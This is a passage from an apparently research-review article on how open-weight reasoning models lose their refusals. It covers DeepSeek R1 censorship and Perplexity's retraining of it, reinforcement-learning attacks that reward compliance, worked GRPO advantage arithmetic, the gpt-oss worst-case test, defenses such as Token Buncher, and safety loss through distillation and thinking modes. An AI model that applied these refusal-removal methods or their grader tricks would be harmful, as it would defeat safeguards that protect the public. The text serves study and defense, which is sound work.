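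The original R1 often doesn't reason about these questions. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 responded to 97.3% of them with a stock statement favorable to China and refused the rest outright. Its chain of thought was empty in both cases. A model trained to reason can thus respond to some topics without reasoning, and safety training that depends on reasoning wouldn't work on those topics.

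R1 sometimes censors after reasoning, too. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it in Mandarin about 646 topics drawn from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Twelve questions produced an error or a blank response. For another 72, the chain of thought contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none. This test is crude, because an answer can discuss a topic in other words, but none of the 20 comparison topics produced the same pattern. Naseh and colleagues would have missed most such cases, because they looked for censored answers that came without reasoning.

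Perplexity used supervised fine-tuning on R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that experts identified about 300 censored topics and that Perplexity gathered 40,000 prompts about them. The company then produced factual answers, each with a chain of thought in R1's style, and trained R1 on them. In Perplexity's own evaluation, the model went from censoring about 85% of sensitive questions to censoring none.

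The same article reports that R1 1776 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 80.96% for R1, and that the two models' scores on three other benchmarks differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 1.16-point gap is less than half a problem. Perplexity concludes in its model card, *R1 1776*, that the retraining had no effect on the model's core reasoning abilities.

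Independent tests partly support the company's account. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in R1 1776's answers to all 10,030 questions. They then had GPT-4.1 and o3 compare these answers with the ones R1 gave when it did reason about the same questions. GPT-4.1 judged R1 more factually accurate 58% of the time, and o3 62.5%. In one case, according to GPT-4.1, R1 1776 wrongly described a Chinese activist as a student leader at Tiananmen Square and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. The judges may have made mistakes. Still, the retraining seems to have made the model more willing to answer but no better informed than R1, and a mathematics benchmark can't detect that.

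The old behavior was also easy to bring back. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters, both in its normal form and after quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that it takes less memory. The quantized version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, none of which the normal version refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's live service had been running the quantized version, while its developers had evaluated the normal one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

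Rounding the weights adds no information about Chinese politics, so if it brings censorship back, fine-tuning probably suppressed the behavior with a small adjustment rather than erasing it. The probe results in the coding models suggest something similar, although what survived in those models was information about harm rather than a habit of refusing.

Researchers disagree on whether DeepSeek's distilled students inherited the censorship. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter student refused many political topics, while Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of its responses to their questions. The two groups used different questions and refusal tests, which may explain some of the disagreement.

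Fine-tuning can add censorship as easily as it removes it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples meant for distillation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this mixture censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. It scored 81.2% on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 84.6% when trained without the censored answers, and scored slightly higher on two other benchmarks. The model also began to answer some unrelated science questions without reasoning first.

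### Accurate answers without intact reasoning

That side effect shows a problem with saying that fine-tuning preserved a model's reasoning. The scores for R1 1776 and the Taiwan experiment measure whether the final answer is right, and a model could keep getting answers right after it stops writing the chain of thought it was trained to produce.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured the two things separately. They call a chain of thought valid if it is complete, nonempty, and distinguishable from the answer. This tests only form, so a valid chain of thought can still be wrong or have no influence on the answer. They fine-tuned four small reasoning models on harmless chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate chain of thought. Such data is common, and training on it rewards a model for going straight to the answer.

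The table shows how often the models still wrote valid reasoning after training with their usual data format, on chemistry and on GSM8K, a school mathematics test that was not part of the training.

| Model | Valid reasoning, chemistry | Valid reasoning, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 0% | 58% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | about 100% |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60% | 45% |

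On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B's accuracy rose to between 50% and 57% as their reasoning disappeared. Judged by accuracy alone, the fine-tuning would have seemed successful.

On mathematics, the loss of reasoning did affect the answers. After the training, Qwen3-8B solved 80% of the problems overall and 98% of those for which it wrote valid reasoning. Overall accuracy is a weighted average,

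accuracy = V × A₁ + (1 − V) × A₂,

where V is the share of responses with valid reasoning, A₁ is the accuracy of those responses and A₂ is the accuracy of the rest. Putting in 80%, 60% and 98% gives an A₂ of about 53%. When the model reasoned, it did so nearly perfectly, but it had stopped reasoning on two problems in five. The responses without valid reasoning may also have been to harder problems, so skipping the reasoning doesn't necessarily account for the whole difference.

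Small changes to the training format could prevent much of this. When an empty reasoning block was placed before each training answer, the distilled Llama model kept valid reasoning on 71% of chemistry questions and all mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B did worse with an empty block than without one. Excluding the block from the training loss, so that the model is not trained to leave it empty, preserved much more reasoning in most models. Training on chains of thought written by a stronger model worked very well for Qwen3-8B and the distilled Llama, but left Olmo-3-7B with valid reasoning on only 22% of the mathematics problems.

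Xu and colleagues attacked the same kind of student model as the distilled Llama 8B, and they also trained it on answers without chains of thought. Their model kept reasoning in the examples they describe, possibly because they trained it for a much shorter time, but they didn't report how often it did so. Perplexity's training answers included chains of thought, which should make this kind of collapse less likely in R1 1776, but the benchmark scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

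Twist and colleagues didn't measure safety, so we don't know whether their models also became more willing to answer harmful requests. The risk is greatest for a model with deliberative alignment, which recalls its safety rules in the chain of thought. If harmless fine-tuning taught such a model to skip that step, it would have to refuse from the first token of its answer, like an ordinary chat model. Its scores on the new task might not reflect the change.

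## Reinforcement learning that rewards compliance

Supervised fine-tuning on answers from another source can disrupt a model's reasoning as well as its refusals. Reinforcement learning can avoid this because it trains the model on its own chains of thought and answers. If the grader rewards compliance instead of correct mathematics, the model can keep its style of reasoning and use it to comply with requests.

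Reinforcement learning trains a model toward whatever behavior the grader rewards. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that using it to make reasoning models safer improved both their safety and their reasoning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used an internal version of the company's reinforcement fine-tuning service to reward models for insecure code or inaccurate advice. After training on 6,000 prompts, the models generally earned close to the maximum reward. Models rewarded for secure code or accurate advice also quickly reached their maximum reward.

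### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and most of the attacks in this section use it as well. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and the grader scores them. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Token Buncher*, give the advantage of answer *i* as

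Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ,

where Rᵢ is its reward, R̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a harmful request and complies in only one. The grader gives that answer 1 and the seven refusals 0. The average reward is 0.125, and the standard deviation is

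σ = √[(0.875² + 7 × 0.125²) / 8] ≈ 0.33.

The compliant answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each refusal about −0.38. Every token in a response, including its chain of thought, gets the same advantage, so training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the compliant answer, and nobody has to write that reasoning for the model.

If all eight answers are refusals, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. If the model complies with probability *p* on each independent attempt, a group of eight contains at least one compliant answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. That is 57% when *p* is 10%, 7.7% when *p* is 1%, and 0.8% when *p* is 0.1%. Firm refusal could therefore slow this kind of attack, since most of the attacker's early computing would be wasted on a model that rarely complies. But each success makes the next one more likely, so the protection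 weakens as training goes on.

A grader that gives partial credit also weakens refusals. Suppose all eight answers are refusals, but one includes some background information and scores 0.1 while the rest score 0. The average and standard deviation are a tenth of what they were when one answer complied fully, so the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38. Training therefore reinforces the least firm refusal as strongly as it reinforced full compliance.

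*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the signal fades in practice, though it studied training meant to make models safer. The study gave Qwen3 and DeepSeek models harmful prompts and used a reward with only two values, safe or unsafe. As the answers within each group became more alike, the signal gradually vanished, even where unsafe behavior remained. A model that refuses every time should be hard to retrain for the same reason, but the study didn't test that.

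### OpenAI's test on gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker could do with its weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and a computing budget of about seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could collect specialized data but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

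The researchers took a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, which had learned to refuse unsafe prompts through deliberative alignment, and trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with such prompts. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, while scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, held steady. This is the most direct evidence that a model can lose the refusals it learned from deliberative alignment and still reason well.

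Wallace and colleagues then trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while human experts scored about 20%. The retrained model beat the experts on this test but did worse than they did at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The researchers credit most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. In cybersecurity, the released model had never refused the test tasks, and further training helped little.

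The retrained models scored below OpenAI's o3 on almost every test. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

The researchers also gave o4-mini the same training against refusals, to test whether gpt-oss was worse at biology because its pretraining had included about half as much biology data. The two models performed similarly. The researchers report o4-mini's benchmark scores but not its refusal rate, so the comparison doesn't show how easily o4-mini stopped refusing.

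The paper also gives no separate cost for removing refusals. The seven-figure budget is an assumption about the whole attack, including the training in biology and cybersecurity, and removing refusals alone may have cost far less. The paper does not compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning for removing them. The test shows that a well-funded expert can remove this model's refusals, but it does not show whether they lasted longer than an ordinary chat model's would have.

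### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on three ordinary chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, giving each method similar computing time on the same two GPUs. Supervised fine-tuning used harmful requests with answers, while reinforcement learning used only the requests and a small model that scored the harmfulness of each response. The researchers tried three learning rates for supervised fine-tuning because its results depend heavily on this setting, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

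The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. WMDP-evil is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which the researchers rewrote so that the user states a malicious purpose.

| Training | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MATH | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 70.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, low learning rate | 30.0% | 87.6% | 70.8% | 30.4% |
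| Supervised, medium learning rate | 65.5% | 33.2% | 61.0% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, high learning rate | 68.1% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 11.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 65.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning either left many refusals in place or badly damaged the model's mathematical ability, while reinforcement learning removed more refusals and did almost no damage. The results were similar for the other two models, and when the researchers trained this one with LoRA. Reinforcement learning took between 1.3 and 1.8 GPU hours per model, a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed, although these models are far smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

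As with gpt-oss, the training probably raised the WMDP-evil score by exposing knowledge that refusals had hidden, rather than by teaching the model dangerous facts. The grader rewarded harmfulness, not accuracy, and a model can't get a question right if it refuses to answer.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause this damage, however. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 64 harmful requests, with answers from a model that had no safety training left. The Qwen model's average accuracy on three tests fell only from 87.9% to 87.7%. Two of those tests were simple text classification, so the average could hide some loss in mathematics, but it would have shown a collapse like the one in the table. How much ability a model loses seems to depend on the examples and the training settings.

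Liu and colleagues also ran both methods on two reasoning models. For reinforcement learning, they used the same 64 requests without the answers. The table shows how often each model then gave a completely harmful answer to 300 other requests, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 33.7% | 80.7% | 93.3% |
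| Qwen3-8B | 10.0% | 83.0% | 89.7% |

Reinforcement learning was again more effective than supervised fine-tuning, but neither method reduced these models' average accuracy. The methods differed more clearly in their effect on reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, the chain of thought was empty, much as in the models that Twist and colleagues trained on answers without reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the models still reasoned, but about how to fulfill the request, without considering ethics.

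One of the study's experiments supports the idea that reasoning protects a model. When the reward depended only on the final answer, attack success on Qwen3-8B reached 69.7% with its chain of thought switched on and 91.5% with it switched off. Comparing a single model with itself avoids the problems of comparing models from different companies.

The protection failed against a stronger version of the attack, which raised the rate with reasoning on to 84.0%. Sampling 16 answers per prompt instead of four raised it further, to 94.1%. The larger groups made almost no difference to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that was already at 96.9%. This is expected, because a model that seldom complies needs a larger group for at least one compliant answer to be likely.

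Liu and colleagues point out that a long chain of thought also dilutes the reward signal, which would slow training whatever the reasoning was about, so deliberation about safety may not be the reason for the delay.

### Defenses that leave nothing to reward

Both defenses below are meant to make a model's answers to harmful requests so uniform that an attacker's grader can't distinguish between them. The developer has to apply these defenses before releasing the weights.

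Token Buncher, the defense that Feng and colleagues propose, works by reducing entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens x. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. A model with almost no entropy writes nearly the same response every time.

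The researchers prove that the size of a training update can't exceed C√H̄, where H̄ is the model's average entropy and C is a constant that depends on the model and the largest possible reward. The proof assumes the model is still close to its starting point, as it is early in an attack. Because of the square root, cutting entropy from 0.69 to 0.06 lowers the limit only by a factor of about 3.5, so the defense has to make the model very nearly certain.

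Minimizing entropy directly on a set of harmful prompts did not generalize well to new ones. After an attack, Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 42.5% of the StrongREJECT prompts. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning for the defense as well, rewarding low entropy on harmful prompts and unchanged behavior on harmless ones.

They also added random noise to the probabilities of tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose when responding to a harmful prompt. The noise has little effect in normal use, but if an attacker trains the model away from refusing, that training amplifies the noise and the output degenerates into nonsense. Under an attack that deliberately raised the model's entropy, the model gave harmful answers 71.9% of the time without the noise and 1.6% of the time with it.

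After standard reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B had a harmful rate of 0.3% with the full Token Buncher defense and 78.6% without it. With four earlier defenses, all designed against supervised fine-tuning, the rates were between 57% and 75%. Token Buncher reduced performance only slightly in normal use, where the model's GSM8K score fell from 89.4% to 87.6%.

The researchers also tested one reasoning model, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The attack raised the undefended model's harmful rate from 37.4% to 70.0%, while the defended model's rate was about 12% both before and after the attack. The defense stopped the attack from raising the harmful rate, but it didn't make a distilled model with little safety training refuse reliably.

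Token Buncher also depends on the defender anticipating the attacker's prompts. When the attack used role-play and invented scenarios that the defensive training hadn't covered, the harmful rate rose to about 14%. Adding some of those prompts to the training brought it back to around zero. An attacker can also begin with supervised fine-tuning, which recovers some harmful behavior but damages the model's abilities. The longest reinforcement learning attack tested ran for 500 steps, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether the defense would withstand the kind of effort OpenAI put into gpt-oss.

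Reward neutralization is a simpler version of the same idea. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Cao (2025) trains a model to answer harmful requests with very short refusals that contain no explanation or alternatives. These refusals are so alike that the attacker's grader, whatever its criteria, has almost no basis for scoring one above another. Cao attacked three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for 200 steps. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 10, the ordinary models ended between 7.3 and 9.0, and the defended ones between 0 and 2.0.

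The evidence for this defense is weaker. Cao trained a separate defense for each of two kinds of harm, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, and tested each on 20 prompts, but did not test ordinary abilities or over-refusal. The same kind of grader supplied both the attack's reward and the harm scores, so a model could score highly by exploiting the grader's mistakes. One attacked model's sample answer about unstable chemicals is too repetitive and incoherent to be useful. The sample from a defended model is also garbled, so at least some of its low harm scores may come from broken output rather than intact refusals.

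Making refusals short and uniform to resist reinforcement learning may also make a model easier to retrain with supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that refusals explaining what is wrong with a request survived further supervised fine-tuning better than fixed ones. Deliberative alignment, by contrast, teaches the model to write a new chain of thought and a specific response each time, which could help a reinforcement learning attack by giving the attacker's grader more differences between responses to reward. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Cao tested a model trained this way.

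### Tests on larger models in 2026

There is little evidence from the largest open-weight models. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) reports refusal-removal experiments on Kimi K2, a 1-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers used ablation, which disables the parts of a model's internal activity associated with refusal, instead of training the model with a new reward. Their results are evidence about whether refusals can be removed at that scale, but not about how well such a model would resist reinforcement learning.

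The British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of its successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026, around the time of the model's release (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They did not measure how much training it would take to remove the model's refusals.

The advantage formula depends on how often the model complies and how much its answers differ, not on the model's size, so a very large model that sometimes complies would still give an attacker a signal to train on. But a larger model needs more computing for every sampled answer and every update. For models much larger than gpt-oss-120b, the computing required may be a bigger obstacle than the safety training.

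## Safety lost through distillation and harmless reasoning training

The experiments described so far were designed to remove a model's refusals, but refusals can also weaken when a developer only wants to improve a model's mathematics or coding. The reasoning examples might teach bad habits, the training method might disturb what the model learned earlier, or thinking before answering might make compliance more likely. Some models never had much safety training, so they had few refusals to lose. Most comparisons between released models don't separate these causes.

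### R1, its distilled model and o3-mini

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models the month after DeepSeek released R1. R1 and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, were trained from the same base model. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student started from the fourth model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the student with Llama shows what distillation changed. The fifth model, o3-mini, is an OpenAI reasoning model trained with deliberative alignment.

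The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely, as judged by GPT-4o. The policy violations come from AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. In the code interpreter test, a user tries to make the model run malicious code or break out of its restricted environment.

| Model | Policy violations | Cyberattacks | Code interpreter |
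|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% |
| Distilled R1 70B | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% |
| V3 | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% |
| R1 | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% |
| o3-mini | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% |

The distilled model did worse than Llama on all three tests. DeepSeek had changed it only through supervised fine-tuning, so that training presumably caused the loss of safety. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause was the content of the examples or the model's new habit of reasoning before answering.

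Distillation didn't weaken every defense. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 82.1% for Llama and 74.6% for the distilled model. The rate was also lower for R1 (73.9%) than for V3 (84.6%). R1 sometimes flagged the danger in its chain of thought and gave a fairly safe answer. In other cases it flagged the danger but still complied, or it accepted the excuse given in the prompt.

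R1 handled policy violations better than V3 but did much worse on the code interpreter test. R1's training combined too many methods to trace these results to any one of them.

o3-mini was far safer than the open models. In another test, the researchers told each model to deceive a simulated victim over several messages. o3-mini made no attempt in 95% of the conversations, while none of the others held back in more than 4%. It also complied fully with 92.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 96.0% for R1, so indiscriminate refusal doesn't explain its lead. A model can evidently reason well and still refuse reliably, though o3-mini differs from DeepSeek's models in too many ways to credit deliberative alignment alone.

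### More useful harmful answers

Xu and colleagues concluded from reading transcripts that reasoning makes harmful answers more useful. Zhou and colleagues tried to measure this by scoring answers to AirBench questions with two reward models. They used only questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, which separates how useful the answers are from how willing the models are to give them. The reasoning models' answers scored higher for helpfulness in both pairs.

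The deception test gave a similar result. On a scale from 0 to 5 that combined persuasion, rapport and argument, V3 scored 2.17 and R1 scored 2.89. Llama scored 1.61 and the distilled model 1.96.

Both measures have weaknesses. Reward models may favor longer and tidier answers, and the reasoning models usually gave more detail and structure. Llama 3.3, one of the tested models, graded the deception. Neither measure checks whether the advice would work. But the two measures agree, and a more capable model would probably give more help once it complies.

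A refusal in the final answer doesn't always prevent harm either, because anyone running an open model can read its chain of thought. On every benchmark tested, GPT-4o rated the chains of thought safe less often than the answers. On the code interpreter test, 38.9% of R1's chains of thought were rated safe, compared with 49.6% of its answers. In one example, a model listed ways into the United Nations' computer network before refusing to help.

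### Small losses in Chinese and models with little to lose

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecommunications company China Unicom found much smaller changes. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, they compared all six of DeepSeek's distilled models with ordinary models of the same families and sizes, using multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content and open questions that a model should decline.

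Average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 76.17% for the ordinary models and 74.00% for the distilled ones. On the open questions, the ordinary models refused 60.65% of the time and the distilled models 59.36%. But harmful answers were rarer after distillation, at 3.13% compared with 5.58%.

Individual models varied widely around the averages. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 9.76 points lower than its counterpart on the multiple-choice questions, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 7.27 points higher. The researchers suggest that the Llama student benefited from Chinese text in DeepSeek's training examples.

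For most of these models, the figures don't compare the same model before and after distillation. The researchers compared every student with an instruction-tuned model, which is trained to follow requests and, usually, to refuse harmful ones. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, only the 70-billion-parameter student started from such a model. The other five started from models without that training, so a student that refuses less than its instruction-tuned relative may not have lost any safety through distillation.

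For the 70-billion-parameter student, where the comparison is sound, accuracy fell from 87.43% to 82.58%. But its refusal rate rose from 52.48% to 55.08%, and its harmful answers fell from 6.91% to 3.46%. Zhou and colleagues found this same student less safe than Llama. DeepSeek's examples may have improved its behavior in Chinese but worsened it in English, or the two sets of tests may measure different things.

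A distilled model's unsafe answers can reflect a lack of safety training in the model it started from, rather than damage from distillation. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,200 harmful prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model gave unsafe answers to 55.2% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The distilled model started from a mathematics model that had not been instruction-tuned, so much of this gap may have existed before distillation.

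Three commercial models that can also reason before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5) gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 4.3% of the prompts. The providers' filters blocked some prompts, but excluding those raises each model's rate by at most about one percentage point.

### Switching thinking on

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same weights, so differences in training can't explain any gap between the two modes. Latif and colleagues compared the modes at four model sizes, using the AILuminate prompts and 436 more harmful requests from SORRY-Bench.

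Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answers were unsafe. The table also gives results from Llama Guard on the AILuminate prompts and from SORRY-Bench's own judge, which scores whether a response fulfills the request. Each cell gives the figure with thinking off, then with thinking on.

| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard | SORRY-Bench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% → 52.8% | 20.1% → 33.3% | 68.8% → 82.8% |
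| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% → 40.8% | 9.3% → 21.8% | 50.6% → 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% → 18.9% | 4.3% → 10.1% | 31.3% → 53.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% → 20.0% | 3.6% → 9.1% | 37.1% → 58.6% |

Thinking made every model less safe according to every judge. The researchers tested significance using Claude Haiku's labels, including only prompts that were answered both with and without thinking. On these prompts, the increases were 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 points. The first three were significant. The fourth, for the 8-billion-parameter model, had a p-value of 0.0535, so a difference at least this large would occur about 5% of the time if thinking had no effect.

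The problem can persist in larger models. The other two judges recorded large increases at 8 billion parameters too. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest increase in the largest Qwen3 model tested. On a different set of harmful requests, HEx-PHI, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, thinking raised the rate of harmful answers from 9.8% to 15.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 7.6% to 23.1% for Qwen3-32B.

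Latif and colleagues also counted a response as unsafe if either the chain of thought or the answer contained harmful help. By this measure, the increases ranged from 5.2 to 13.4 points, and all four were clearly significant. Part of the difference comes from the measure itself, because a model with thinking switched off has no chain of thought to judge.

A model can become less safe without reasoning much better. In Yan and colleagues' tests, thinking nearly doubled the harmful rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 7.4% to 14.1%, but its accuracy on competition mathematics barely changed (41.7% and 42.1%).

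They found a possible reason inside Qwen3-4B. With thinking off, the model's input ends with an empty reasoning block. When the model refused, certain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, focused on this block. Disabling these heads weakened the internal signal for refusal. Some of the model's safety training may therefore depend on the non-thinking format, which changes when the block fills with reasoning.

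Thinking can make a model slightly more compliant initially and still slow down an attempt to retrain it. The simpler version of Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack worked less well on Qwen3-8B with thinking on.

Rewording the requests reduced the difference between the modes. Latif and colleagues tried 20 variations, including slang, translations and appeals to authority. Neither mode protects much against a user who tries several phrasings. With the most effective variation for each model, the SORRY-Bench judge found that Qwen3 fulfilled 92.6% to 95.3% of requests with thinking off and 97.9% to 99.1% with it on.

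### The two branches of OLMo 3

OLMo 3's developers released copies of the model from each main stage of training, so researchers can check when it becomes less safe, which they can't do with a thinking switch. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct and Think versions start from the same base model. Each then goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of unsafe answers that Latif and colleagues found after each stage.

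| Stage | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| Preference training | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Both branches ended much safer than the base model, but Think was less safe than Instruct by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. The SORRY-Bench difference narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

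The gap was already 5.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 9.0 on AILuminate after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning narrowed it, so that stage probably didn't cause it. Training on chains of thought may not have caused it either, because the branches also used different data and objectives. The Instruct examples might have taught refusal better.

### Reasoning-induced misalignment

Yan and colleagues use the term "reasoning-induced misalignment" for a model giving harmful answers to harmful requests more often as its reasoning gets stronger. This can happen when thinking is switched on or when the model is trained on harmless problems.

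To test the effect of training, they fine-tuned eight models on mathematics. One dataset, MATH401, contains calculations without a chain of thought, while GSM8K includes worked solutions. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini produce two versions of a set of longer solutions, one with shortcuts removed and one with shortcuts added. The shortcuts included confirming a first guess without checking it, relying on familiar rules of thumb, and following only part of the instructions.

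The table shows the change in each model's harmful rate, in percentage points. The last four models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token.

| Model | MATH401 | GSM8K | Shortcuts removed | Shortcuts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.2 | +8.7 | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | +1.5 | +5.8 | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.6 | +11.3 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
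| OLMo2-1B | −4.7 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.4 | −0.1 | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +4.0 | +14.2 | +29.2 | +36.0 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −2.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 | +4.6 |

Training on GSM8K raised the harmful rate by about 5 points on average, compared with 1 point for MATH401. To test whether exposure to mathematical text was enough to cause the increase, the researchers kept the same questions but trained the models only to copy information from them. This left the harmful rate almost unchanged.

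The two edited versions had solutions of similar length. All eight models became less safe after training on the version with shortcuts, but five became safer after training on the version without them. Careless reasoning therefore seems to reduce safety more than long reasoning does.

Several results don't fit this explanation. OLMo2-1B's harmful rate fell by 4.7 points after training on MATH401 and by 3.7 after training on another dataset with worked solutions. Adding shortcuts made almost no difference. Training on bare calculations reduced Qwen3-4B's safety more than training on GSM8K did, although the calculations contained no reasoning to imitate. Mixtral-8x7B became much less safe even when the solutions had no shortcuts.

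### Shared neurons

Yan and colleagues suspected that mathematics and safety compete for the same neurons. They rewrote each harmful request so that the model was sure to refuse it, then selected the neurons whose activity increased most.

Setting these neurons to zero raised the harmful rate by 13.3 points on average, while setting randomly chosen neurons to zero lowered it by 2.2. Zeroing these neurons also reduced mathematical accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for the random neurons. Some neurons therefore appear to support both safety and mathematical ability.

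The researchers next measured whether training reused these neurons for mathematics. Roughly, let *d* be the average drop in their activity on harmful requests and *g* the average growth on mathematics problems. The measure, called reciprocal activation shift, is

RAS = 2*dg* / (*d* + *g*).

The measure is high only when both changes are large. If *d* and *g* are both 1, it is 1. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, it is only 0.19, although their sum is the same.

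Across eight checkpoints from Qwen3-4B's training on GSM8K, this measure correlated at 0.89 with the rise in harmful answers. The correlation averaged 0.65 over four models, compared with 0.23 for KL divergence, but was only 0.30 for Phi-3.5-Mini. A correlation across checkpoints from a single training run is weak evidence of causation, since any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated.

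### Opposing directions

Neurons with two functions are hard to repair because switching them off damages both functions. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for directions in the model's activations. The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, which correspond to a point in a space with many dimensions. Moving that point in a particular direction can make a certain behavior more likely.

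The researchers paired each of 520 harmful requests with a refusal and with a compliant answer. At each layer, they averaged the difference in activations between the two to get a safety direction, which points toward refusing. They found a reasoning direction in the same way, by comparing correct solutions with the model's own mistakes.

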